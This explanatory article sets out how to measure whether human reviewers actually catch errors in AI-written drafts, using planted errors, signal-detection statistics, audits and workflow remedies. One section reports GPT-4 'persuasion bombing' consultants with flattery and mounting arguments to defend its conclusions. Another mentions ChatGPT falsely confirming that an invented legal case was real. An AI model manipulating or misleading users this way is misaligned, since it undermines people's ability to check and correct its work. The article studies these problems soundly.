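Here *z* is the inverse normal function, which turns a share into a position on a bell curve. It gives 0 for 50%, about 1 for 84% and −1.28 for 10%, and most spreadsheets include it. A *d'* of 0 means the reviewer objects to wrong and sound drafts at the same rate. A *c* of 0 means the share of wrong drafts the reviewer misses equals the share of sound drafts they flag. A higher *c* means the reviewer is more reluctant to object.

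Suppose three reviewers take the same test.

| | Errors caught (*H*) | Sound drafts flagged (*F*) | d' | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 |
| David | 40% | 2% | 1.80 | 1.15 |
| Eva | 12% | 10% | 0.11 | 1.23 |

For Clara, z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.10) is −1.282. The difference between them is 1.806, and half their sum with the sign reversed is 0.379.

David can tell wrong drafts from sound ones as well as Clara can, but he catches far fewer errors because he objects only when he is very sure. If he objected as readily as Clara, he would match her results, catching about 70% of the errors and flagging about 10% of the sound drafts. Training him to recognise errors would therefore not address the problem. He may need to hear that the clinic would rather have a few more false alarms, or he may need an easier way to object. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues,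 people objected less when they also had to type in the right figure.

Whether David should change his criterion depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. In 1,000 drafts with 100 errors, he misses 30 more errors than Clara but raises 72 fewer false alarms. His criterion is better than hers if a miss does less than 2.4 times as much harm as a false alarm.

Peh and colleagues give a general rule for the best criterion. In the rule's simplest form, the reviewer multiplies the ratio of sound to wrong drafts by the harm of a false alarm relative to that of a miss, takes the natural logarithm, and divides by d' to get the best *c*. If a miss does ten times as much harm as a false alarm, the product here is 9 × 0.1, or 0.9, and the best *c* is about −0.06. David would then catch 83% of the errors and flag 20% of the sound drafts, so even Clara is too reluctant to flag drafts when a miss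 does this much harm.

Clara still misses 30% of the errors. To help her catch more without raising more false alarms, the clinic has to increase her sensitivity, perhaps by putting the patient's record next to the draft.

Eva is an example of displaced review. She flags as many sound drafts as Clara, so she may look just as conscientious, but only about 12% of the drafts she flags are wrong, compared with 10% of all drafts. Telling her to be stricter would hardly help. If she objected to half of all drafts, she would catch about 52% of the errors and flag 48% of the sound drafts. She may lack time, the source documents or knowledge of the subject, and if the clinic can't provide what she needs, somebody else should do the review.

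A reviewer's sensitivity can also differ between kinds of error. With a false alarm rate of 10%, the catch rates that Beck and colleagues found give a d' of 2.2 for misspelt figures and 0.8 for figures that broke a definition. A team that plants several kinds of error should calculate *H* for each kind.

Overall accuracy can hide a change in the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a certain theme. Some saw an AI's recommendation, which was right 70% of the time. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people without AI, but they needed less evidence to say the theme was there. Their *c* was 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on what else the screen showed. (Here *c* measured readiness to see a theme, not readiness to object to the AI.) People who could explore the evidence with AI tools but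 got no recommendation showed no clear shift.

#### When a reviewer catches everything or nothing

The formulas break down if a reviewer catches all the errors or flags no sound drafts, because z is infinite at 0% and 100%. The usual remedy, which Peh and colleagues also use, is to add half a catch to the number of catches and one to the number of errors, and to do the same for false alarms and sound drafts:

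*H* = (errors caught + 0.5) / (errors planted + 1)

*F* = (sound drafts flagged + 0.5) / (sound drafts + 1)

With the correction, a reviewer who catches 10 out of 10 errors and flags none of 40 sound drafts has an *H* of 95.5%, an *F* of 1.2% and a d' of 3.9. A reviewer who catches 5 out of 5 errors and flags none of 20 sound drafts has a d' of only 3.4, despite also making no mistakes. The team should therefore apply the correction to everybody and compare only reviewers who had the same number of drafts.

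### Asking for the reviewer's own answer first

Planted errors alone can't show whether an AI draft changed a reviewer's mind, because a doctor who accepts a wrong dose in a draft might have chosen the same dose herself. To find out, a team can have reviewers record their own answer, then show them the AI's and let them revise. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice, and 20 of them used this design.

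Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced two measures for it in 2023. Both use only cases where the person and the AI disagree at first and one of them is right.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person kept the right answer.

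Suppose a doctor sorts 100 messages into urgent and routine, sees how an AI sorted them, and then decides.

| Doctor's first answer | AI's answer | Messages | Doctor's final answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 65 | 65 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 40%. The AI raised her accuracy from 75% to 84%, which might please the clinic, but she would have scored 85% by copying the AI every time. She usually gave up her correct answers when the AI contradicted them.

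She switched in 21 of the 30 disagreements, or 70%. Researchers often report this figure, the switch fraction, but *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) explains that it describes how much people rely on AI, not whether they should have. It is more useful to split the figure by whether the AI was right. The doctor switched 75% of the time when it was right and 60% when it was wrong, so she could tell the difference, but not well. If the two relative measures add up to 100%, as they would for somebody who tossed a coin at every disagreement, the person's switching doesn't depend on whether the AI is right.

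The two measures can also change independently. *Explain To Decide* (2023) reports that in the experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, the AI's explanations affected relative AI reliance (how people responded to good advice) but had no significant effect on relative self-reliance (how well they resisted bad advice).

Both measures ignore the last row of the table. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies this by arguing that when two answers agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI. Ignoring that row makes sense for a study of reliance, but for the clinic those five messages are errors that got past the doctor, and a count of planted errors would include them.

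Recording an answer first also changes the review that the team wants to measure. A doctor who has already decided that a message is urgent is better placed to notice that the AI got it wrong than one who sees the AI's answer straight away. She may therefore catch more errors in the test than in her normal work.

The design is also harder to use for letters, because they have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly used these measures on tasks with a fixed answer, and that 20 of the 22 studies tested lay people or crowd workers. Before doctors open the draft, a clinic could ask them to write down only the main decision, such as the dose or whether the patient needs an appointment, and then score that decision.

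### Rare errors, small samples and reviewers who suspect a test

A team needs many planted errors to measure a reviewer's catch rate precisely. If Clara's 70% came from 10 errors, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%, and David's could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. With 50 errors each, the ranges narrow to 55–82% and 26–55%. Even a reviewer who catches 10 errors out of 10 could be missing up to 26% in the long run, by the arithmetic that Peh and colleagues use to vet their test questions. To show with 95% confidence that a reviewer misses fewer than 10% of errors, the team needs the reviewer to catch 29 in a row, or 59 in a row for fewer than 5%.

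Planting errors in a larger share of drafts makes the test shorter but less like normal work. Suppose 1% of a clinic's drafts are wrong and each doctor reviews 50 a day. If the clinic plants errors in another 1%, a doctor needs 100 working days to see 50 planted errors. At 10% she needs only ten days, but errors are then about eleven times as common as usual, and she will probably catch a larger share of them than she normally does.

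Ten doctors could review 50 planted errors in ten days even at the lower rate. Their combined results would be enough to judge the clinic's review as a whole, but not any single doctor. The team should also use many different errors, because 50 reviews of the same five errors would show little about how well doctors catch other errors.

Even at 1%, planted errors double the number of errors that reviewers see, which may keep them more alert. Airports want this effect. When a clinic ends a two-week test, its doctors will probably catch a somewhat smaller share of errors than they did during it.

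Reviewers may also work out which drafts are tests. The nine airport screeners whom Riz à Porta and colleagues interviewed said nothing outside the image, such as a noise or short delay, revealed which threats were projected. Documents offer more clues, including an odd time stamp or a patient nobody at the clinic has met. The team can ask reviewers afterwards which drafts they took for tests and check how often they were right. It can also have an expert recheck a random sample of ordinary drafts that passed review. If reviewers catch nearly all the planted errors but the expert finds many real ones, the planted errors were too easy or too conspicuous.

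A clinic could find errors that reviewers notice but leave in by adding a box where doctors can record doubts without having to rewrite anything. Dong and colleagues similarly recorded agreement separately from revisions.

The clinic could also borrow an idea from Peh and colleagues, who switch the AI off once people have handed in their work and ask them what the work says. Suppose a doctor has just approved a letter with a wrong dose, and the clinic hides the letter and asks her what dose it gave. If she has no idea, she may not have read that line. If she remembers the dose and thinks it is correct, she needs better information about the medicine. If she says it looked too high but she assumed the system had checked it, she had already found the error, and more training in finding errors won't help.

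## What can approval rates, edits and review times show?

Most teams don't plant errors, so they have only what their software already records, such as how many drafts each reviewer approved, how much text changed and how long the page was open. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) uses waiting times, merge rates and comment counts as stand-ins for reviewers' effort, which it treats as something researchers can't observe directly. But none of these figures depends on whether the draft was right, so each could come from either checking review or displaced review.

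### Approval rates

A doctor who approves 98% of AI-written drafts may have a good language model, or she may not be reading them. One who rejects a third may be catching errors or may dislike the model's tone. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean good oversight, and recommends reading individual cases as well. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), a proposal for measuring how companies use AI, mentions how often people override the AI and how accurate those overrides are as two common indicators. Accuracy would show which explanation is right, but measuring it requires someone to determine which overrides were correct.

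The reasons for a decision are often missing too. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) found no visible reason for 33.1% of the rejected pull requests from AI agents. Of the accepted ones, 15.4% had needed feedback or direct changes from a reviewer. The rest may have been good code, or someone may have merged them without reading them.

An approval may not come from the person whose name is on it. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a London start-up with three engineers, where Manji was the technical lead and AI agents did much of the work. The company required someone other than the author to approve every change. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, all 263 changes to the main version of the product, excluding automatic updates, had such an approval. But for 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an AI agent through Manji's account. Manji had made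 some of these decisions personally and left others to the agents, without recording which were which.

The start-up's log also didn't distinguish conditional approvals from ordinary ones. One engineer approved two changes on condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. The platform recorded both as ordinary approvals, as if the engineer had noticed no problem, and both changes went in without the fix.

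A rising approval rate can also reflect a different way of supervising. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can approve each action or let the agent act without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study as reprinted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they oversee the agent. That is plausible, but people also interrupt to add an instruction they forgot, and the logs don't show whether the interruptions prevented any errors.

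### How much text changed

A reviewer may change very little because the draft was excellent or because she wasn't paying attention. Heavy editing can mean that she corrected many errors, or that she rewrote the style and left an error in, as some of the doctors in Biro's experiment may have done.

In the Californian pilot of AI-written visit notes, Taylor and colleagues collected both editing figures and doctors' ratings of the drafts. Ear, nose and throat specialists reported no errors in the 26 drafts they rated, yet they typically changed 34.4% of the words. Doctors in internal medicine did report errors, but typically changed only 9.5%. The ratings and the editing figures come from different sets of notes, and only 21 specialist notes had editing figures. Still, judging by the amount of editing would have wrongly suggested that the specialists' drafts had more errors than those in internal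 medicine.

*Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors, had similar results. Of the 141 doctors who used AI to write notes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the notes, while 41% said they corrected nearly all of theirs. The two groups may not overlap, but many of the changes probably didn't fix errors.

Many edits involve clinical content, though. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, classified 713 edits to AI-written notes at another Californian hospital. They found that 40% of the edits involved tests, procedures or lab orders, 27% involved medicines, and only 7% changed language style, such as politeness or how certain a statement sounded. (One edit could fall into several categories.) Guo and colleagues didn't check whether the drafts or final notes were correct, so we don't know how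 many edits removed an error.

The size of an edit is a poor guide to its importance. In one example, an edit replaces "one pump" of an epilepsy medicine with "500 mg". This changes only two words, but correcting the dose matters more to the patient than adding a better closing paragraph, which would change far more text.

### Time spent

Review time alone doesn't show how careful a review was. A reviewer may take a long time because they are being careful, are confused or have left the screen, and may finish quickly because they skimmed or because they know the subject and have the evidence at hand.

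Beck and colleagues found almost no linear relationship between how long people spent checking emissions figures and how accurate their checks were (the correlation was below 0.04). People spent an average of 54 seconds on tables with a wrong figure and 55 seconds on tables with a correct one.

When the researchers divided people into four groups by how long they took and controlled for age, attitudes to AI and other traits, those who took longer missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, although they also raised more false alarms. But a manager who looked only at the raw times could not have picked out the good reviewers.

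Very short review times are more informative. Nobody can read a 300-word letter in two seconds, so a doctor who approves one that quickly either read it earlier or didn't read it.

AI can also change how people spend their time. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which doctors with AI drafts spent longer reading, took as long as before to reply and sent longer replies. They may have been checking the drafts, or may just have had more to read.

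Software projects often record only the time between a proposal and its acceptance. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of the accepted pull requests by AI agents in its sample were merged within six minutes. Those that received a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours, but most of that time could have been spent waiting. The times also don't show whether a person or a program accepted the change.

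### Comments and sources opened

The number of comments alone doesn't show how closely a reviewer read the work. She may leave many because she read closely or because she asked for the same correction five times, and she may leave none because she never looked or because she checked everything and found nothing wrong.

Whether AI or human pull requests appear to receive more review comments can depend on how researchers count. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests received no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. Yet *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* found that agents' pull requests received more comments on average. The two papers used different data, but both results could hold even for the same projects if most of the agents' pull requests drew no comments and a few drew very long discussions.

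Long, thoughtful comments are no longer good evidence of a person's attention. At Manji's company, an engineer approved eight related changes within ten minutes, and each approval came with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The engineer uses AI agents to read the code and draft reviews, then checks their findings. The log can't show how carefully the engineer checked the findings for these eight changes.

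The record of which sources a reviewer opened is probably the most useful of these figures, because finding an error often requires evidence from outside the draft. Both engineers told Manji that their reviews had mattered when they tested a change against something other than the changed code. One ran a test five times and it failed three times, although the official check had passed.

The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* caught 48% of planted errors when it could look up three lines of the source, and all of them when it could look up nine. Human reviewers are less predictable. A doctor may open the patient's record out of habit and overlook an allergy listed there, just as radiologists can look directly at a cancer and dismiss it. A doctor who doesn't open the record may have approved the draft without reading it, or may remember the conversation it describes.

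Logs are still useful for noticing change. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the shares of notes that doctors edit heavily or not at all, as an early warning of changes in vigilance. If the share of unedited notes doubles in March, the hospital should find out why. The doctors may have stopped reading, or the supplier may have improved the model.

### Auditing work after review

To find out which, the hospital needs to know how many errors remain. It can take a random sample of approved work and have someone competent check it against the sources, without knowing who approved it. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only errors that somebody noticed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing cases where the reviewer agreed with the machine, since these include the errors the reviewer missed.

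Such an audit would distinguish Anna from Ben, even though both approved 90% of their drafts. The auditor would expect to find about four errors in 200 drafts that Anna approved and about 20 in 200 that Ben approved. To find false alarms, the auditor also has to check drafts that the reviewers rejected or changed.

A low number of remaining errors doesn't prove that the reviewer removed any, because the drafts may have been good to begin with. The team should therefore save each draft before review and audit both the draft and the reviewed version. In this invented example, the team audits 500 letters and finds the following:

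| | Errors |
|---|---|
| In the drafts | 50 |
| Removed by the reviewer | 33 |
| Added by the reviewer | 3 |
| In the approved letters | 20 |

The reviewer caught 66% of the errors, but her review reduced the number of errors by only 60%, because three of her changes made letters worse. Separate auditors should read the versions from before and after review, or the same auditor should read them in random order some weeks apart, without being told which is which.

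*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* combined editing figures with a blind comparison of this kind. It measured how many characters doctors in training had changed in summaries of hospital stays. Eight senior doctors then compared pairs of edited summaries without knowing whether an AI or a physician had written the originals. They judged general quality, so a team that wanted to measure how well the editors checked the summaries would have to ask its reviewers to count errors too.

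Auditors also miss errors, which can make the reviewer seem more effective than they are. Suppose the drafts contain 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones, and the reviewer catches 72 of the easy ones and none of the hard ones. If the auditor finds every easy error but only half of the hard ones, the auditor counts 90 errors before review and 18 after it. That is a reduction of 80%, when the true reduction is 72%. A second auditor can help, but not if both auditors lack the knowledge needed to spot the same errors.

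### Sending some work through without review

Comparing the AI's draft with the reviewed version shows what the reviewer changed, but not what would happen without review. For example, someone who writes instructions for an AI that drafts a clinic's letters may leave out details because a doctor will add them later. Without review, that person might be more careful, or a receptionist might catch some of the same errors before the letters went out.

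A team can measure the effect of the whole review step by randomly letting some low-risk work skip it. Suppose a clinic does this with one in ten of its 10,000 routine appointment letters. Just before the letters go out, an auditor checks the 1,000 that skipped review and 1,000 that didn't, so she can still correct any errors. She finds errors in 40 of the unreviewed letters and 10 of the reviewed ones.

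Review therefore prevented about three errors per 100 letters, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.4. Comparing letters doctors chose to review with those they didn't would not have shown this, because doctors probably choose the difficult ones. The result applies only to appointment letters. The clinic shouldn't run the same experiment on medication advice, where one unreviewed error could seriously harm a patient.

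If review takes two minutes per letter, the clinic spends 200 minutes to prevent three errors, or about 67 minutes per error. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

### Time saved and errors let through

*Counting the Bandages* applies the same reasoning to AI assistance as a whole. Two analysts might receive the same AI-written brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the sources, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and accepts it after six minutes. The second analyst looks better if only time is measured, but someone else will have to deal with the two wrong figures.

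Lijo therefore proposes reporting two measures together, based on finished work done with and without AI:

time saved = 1 − (average time with AI / average time without AI)

excess escaped errors = share of finished work with an error, with AI − same share without AI

An independent auditor should check the work from both groups without knowing which used AI. The times have to come from records, because people are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

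If AI saves time without adding errors, the decision is easy. If it saves time but lets more errors through, the team needs to know how expensive an error would have to be to cancel out the benefit:

break-even cost = minutes saved per task / excess escaped errors

In Lijo's example, AI saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks. Over 100 tasks, it saves 1,800 minutes, so it saves time overall only if each extra error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

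Lijo also calculates the break-even cost for an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who deliberately chose a business problem that the AI handled badly and gave it to consultants.

| | Average time | Correct answers | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 37.7 minutes | 84.5% | – |
| GPT-4 | 30.9 minutes | 70.6% | 49 minutes |
| GPT-4 and an introduction to using it | 26.2 minutes | 60.0% | 47 minutes |

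Using AI would have saved time overall here only if someone could find and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes. That seems optimistic for advice a client may already have acted on.

The clinic's 67 minutes is also a break-even point, but in the opposite direction. Review takes time and prevents errors, so it is worthwhile if preventing an error is worth more than 67 minutes of review. Because the clinic's estimate of prevented errors is uncertain, the break-even point could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 122 minutes.

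A team can calculate the break-even cost without first agreeing on how many minutes catching an error is worth. But it still has to estimate that number before it can decide anything, and some harm to patients can't sensibly be measured in minutes. The formula also counts a misspelt street and a wrong dose as one error each, so a team should calculate the break-even cost separately for serious errors.

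### How many clean audits are enough?

A team may want to stop reviewing some kind of work because the AI rarely gets it wrong. In the earlier example, it could stop if the error rate were below 0.85%, which it could establish with about 352 audits that find no errors. The audits need to use drafts that no reviewer has corrected.

Suppose it audits *k* randomly chosen drafts and finds no errors. If the true error rate were *q*, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − *q*)^*k*. The team can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below *q* once this chance is no more than 5%. That gives

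*k* = ln 20 / −ln(1 − *q*), or roughly 3/*q*

because ln 20 is almost exactly 3 and, for small error rates, −ln(1 − *q*) is close to *q*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Error rate to rule out | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% | about 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Fifty clean letters in a row are weak evidence that the AI is reliable, because they are compatible with an error rate of almost 6%. Allowing for even one error considerably increases the number of audits needed. A team that planned to allow one would need about 560 audits to conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.85%.

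The calculation assumes that the auditor finds every error. If she misses a third of them, 352 clean audits rule out only an error rate above about 1.3%. It also assumes that the drafts are independent. In Lijo's experiment, an AI wrote 140 briefs without a natural error, which would put its error rate below 2.1%. But the briefs came from only 20 sets of company reports, so Lijo calls the count of 140 generous. Still, about 67 clean audits are enough to rule out that experiment's break-even error rate of 4.5%, so skipping the review would have been reasonable.

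A new version of the model may make different errors, so the team has to start counting again when its supplier updates the software.

| Measure | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | How often an account approved drafts | Whether a person decided, or whether approval depended on the draft being right |
| Text changed | How much the wording changed | Whether any errors disappeared |
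| Time spent | That some reviews were too short for reading | That a long review was careful |
| Comments | Which objections are on record | How closely anyone read the work |
| Sources opened | Whether the reviewer opened the evidence | Whether she noticed what it showed |
| Blind audit after review | How many errors escaped | How many the reviewer removed |
| Blind audit before and after | What share of errors review removed | What would happen without a review step |
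| Randomly skipping review | The effect of review on that kind of work | Its effect on riskier work |
| Time saved and excess escaped errors | The error cost at which AI stops paying off | What an error really costs |
| A run of clean audits | An upper limit on the error rate | That the next version will do as well |

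## Which changes to a workflow keep reviewers checking?

When reviewers approve most of the planted errors, some remedies help them tell wrong drafts from sound ones, while others only make them object more often. The most successful remedies have given people something specific to look at, such as a doubtful sentence or the page that supports a claim. Getting people to think harder has worked less reliably.

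### Highlighting doubtful passages

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes an experiment at Accenture, a consulting firm, in the early days of ChatGPT. Staff whose job is researching companies had to write two company summaries and could use as much of a ChatGPT draft as they liked. Chakraborty, who was Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, reports in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (2024) that 140 people took part.

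One group saw the plain draft. A second saw possibly false statements in orange and, below the draft, a list in blue of material the draft had left out. A third group also saw purple highlights on text that was probably right.

| | Plain draft | Errors and omissions marked | Probably correct text marked too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | no clear difference | 43% |
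| Extra time, second summary | – | no clear difference | 61% |

People with the plain draft missed more errors than those with highlights, 31% more in the first summary and 10% more in the second. These are relative differences, so they don't show what share of the errors either group caught.

The highlights probably helped by showing people where to look. The researchers called them "friction", meaning that they slowed people down and made them think, but the third group took much longer than the second and detected no more omissions. People who had a list of the missing material in front of them still overlooked about half of it.

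The researchers made these highlights with a mixture of software and human judgement rather than with a working tool, which would overlook some errors. They also left some errors unmarked on purpose, which could have shown whether people stop searching the rest of a text once software has marked parts of it, but the article gives no separate catch rate for those errors. In experiments by Matzen and colleagues, people did find fewer of the targets that a machine had left unmarked.

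Afterwards, all three groups gave nearly the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the errors to look for. Chakraborty concludes that people overestimate their ability to find errors. The answers could also mean people had learned nothing from the highlights, in which case the benefit would disappear without them.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) similarly found that when people used an AI system to search for information, colour-coded highlights helped them detect errors and make more accurate decisions.

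Highlighting a model's uncertainty about its answer has worked less well. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half the answers were wrong. Some people saw an uncertainty score for the whole answer, others a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and others the uncertain words in red.

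None of these displays made people more accurate. They got 62% to 65% of the questions right, compared with 66% for people who saw no scores. People who saw the diagram also checked less. They opened the answer's links for an estimated 32% of questions instead of 56%, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. The red words made people agree with the AI slightly more often. Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident when they are wrong, and they deliberately left this flaw in. A reviewer who relies on such a score is using the model's own confidence to choose which sentences to check.

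Highlighting the facts that support an AI answer can also encourage approval. In *HoT* (2025), people checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions about 15 seconds faster when the answers highlighted facts from the question, but they were also more inclined to believe that an answer was right.

### Making people think before they approve

"Cognitive forcing" means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept a machine's answer. The software may hide the answer for a while, or ask for the person's own answer first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least for single decisions. But it cites another experiment in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the bias, particularly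 among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

The best test on written drafts is by Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI's plan and draft. Three of the tasks contained a planted error. Before judging the draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to say what would happen if one of its steps changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

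The group that looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, which is the basis for the abstract's claim that this exercise "most effectively reduced overreliance". But this group did clearly better only than the group that answered the what-if questions, and its advantage over people who answered no questions could be due to chance. People considered the what-if questions more helpful, although the group that answered them accepted the most faulty drafts.

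In a second analysis, which adjusted for the task and for people's traits, looking for assumptions even cut the odds of a correct judgement by more than half compared with no questions. This analysis also reversed which tasks were hard, so it may have mixed up correct and incorrect judgements. Until somebody resolves this, the experiment is poor evidence that such questions help.

Asking reviewers for their own answer has a better rationale, because they can then compare the draft with it, but it doesn't guarantee that they will object to its errors. Dong and colleagues tested teaching experts who had scored every video themselves, and the experts still objected to fewer than half of the planted errors.

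A doctor who works out the whole reply first also does most of the work that the draft was meant to save. Ghosh and colleagues mention earlier research by Buçinca and colleagues in which people often disliked the most effective forms of forcing. A clinic could limit the extra work by asking doctors for only the main decision first.

### Putting the evidence next to the claim

In the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, people accepted fewer wrong answers when checking an answer was easier than working it out. Links to sources are the most common attempt to make written work easier to check.

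*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) tested such links on real court files. When someone sued by a debt collector doesn't respond, a court can rule against them by default, but it must first check that the collector's papers meet the legal requirements. Attorneys at the Los Angeles court spend about four minutes on each case. Of 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment, 4% had a defect that should have prevented it.

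The researchers trained 66 law students to check seven requirements per case. In half of the reviews, the student worked alone. In the other half, the student also saw an AI's verdict on each requirement, with quotations linked to the original pages.

| | Without AI | With AI and quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 88% | 94% |
| Defects caught, of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Sound requirements rejected | 11% | 6% |
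| Average time per requirement | 49 seconds | 37 seconds |

(The figures in the middle rows follow from the rates that Worledge and colleagues report.) The students with AI caught more defects and raised only about half as many false alarms, so they were better at telling sound papers from defective ones (*d'* rose from about 1.9 to 2.6). They were also faster, which is rare among these remedies, and saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for one fact.

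The experiment doesn't show how much of this was due to the quotations, because no group saw the AI's verdicts without them. The AI alone was right about 93% of the time, so the students could have reached nearly the same accuracy by copying it. Students who saw the AI's verdicts did catch most of its mistakes, but students who hadn't seen them generally did better on the requirements the AI got wrong.

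Other evidence suggests that highlighting passages in a source helps more than summarising it. Worledge and colleagues cite an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues with 206 law students. AI highlights in legal complaints cut the time the students needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality.

Links to sources don't help a reviewer notice what a draft leaves out. *From Process to Evidence* mentions a New York judge who complained of AI-generated filings that ignored decisions by the appeal court with authority over the case. Every citation in such a filing could still lead to a real and relevant case. To catch omissions, the reviewer needs a list of what the document should contain, drawn up without looking at the draft.

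#### Tests and comparisons between versions

For code, running a test takes seconds and can replace part of the reading, but the reviewer then depends on the test. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined the software that an earlier study had used to sort correct programs from faulty ones. For one well-known set of programming problems, the software never ran the lines that compare a program's result with the right answer. Farrag audited and corrected the labels, but further examples exposed defects in 79 programs that had passed the audit.

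A reviewer should find out what a test checks before relying on it. One simple way is to put a known error into the program and see whether the test fails.

Showing the differences between two versions also saves reading. If a doctor has already checked a standard letter about cataract surgery and the AI changes two sentences for a particular patient, she can concentrate on those two. This works only if the earlier version was right and still suits the patient. It does little for a letter the AI wrote from scratch, because every sentence is new. The experiments described here didn't measure how many more errors people catch this way, so the case for it rests on reasoning about how it works.

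### Asking the model to justify itself

A reviewer who doubts a draft may ask the model whether it is sure. Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied what happened when consultants at Boston Consulting Group did this with GPT-4. Walsh reports in *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users* that 72 consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in GPT-4's replies.

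When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically defended it with more statistics and other supporting detail. If they persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be more careful, but kept its conclusion. When they challenged it further, it used a wider mix of arguments and reassurance. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244. Walsh describes the 72 as those who tried to validate GPT-4's answers, so the 244 may include people who never challenged it.

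These results describe what GPT-4 wrote, but not how many consultants gave up a correct objection because of it or whether they would have done better by checking elsewhere. Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that the business case may not have had a correct answer, in which case defending a recommendation was not necessarily a mistake. He also objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023, and he is right that the study is weak evidence about current models.

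But a more general reason not to rely on a model's defence of its own work is that the defence may contain no new evidence. The New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether a case it had invented was real got a reassuring answer. When Chen, Li and colleagues showed tutors GPT-4's reasons along with its verdicts, the tutors accepted more of the wrong verdicts.

It is better to ask for something the reviewer can check without the model, such as the page of the patient's record that gives the dose. Randazzo and colleagues likewise recommend checking facts outside the chat, and they suggest having a separate AI criticise the first one's work.

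### Help from a second AI

A second AI can read everything without tiring, but its usefulness depends on how many errors it finds and how much work its own mistakes create. Litvak tested eleven AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best caught 71 and the worst 30. Together, the eleven reviewers, some of them versions of the same model, caught 93, so different systems find different errors.

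Litvak didn't measure false alarms, but the number of comments gives an idea of the work involved. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers. That is about 51 per paper, of which about seven matched a planted error. Some of the others may also have been right, since the original papers had flaws too. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper. Many must have been duplicates, but someone would still have to sort through them to find the 93 catches.

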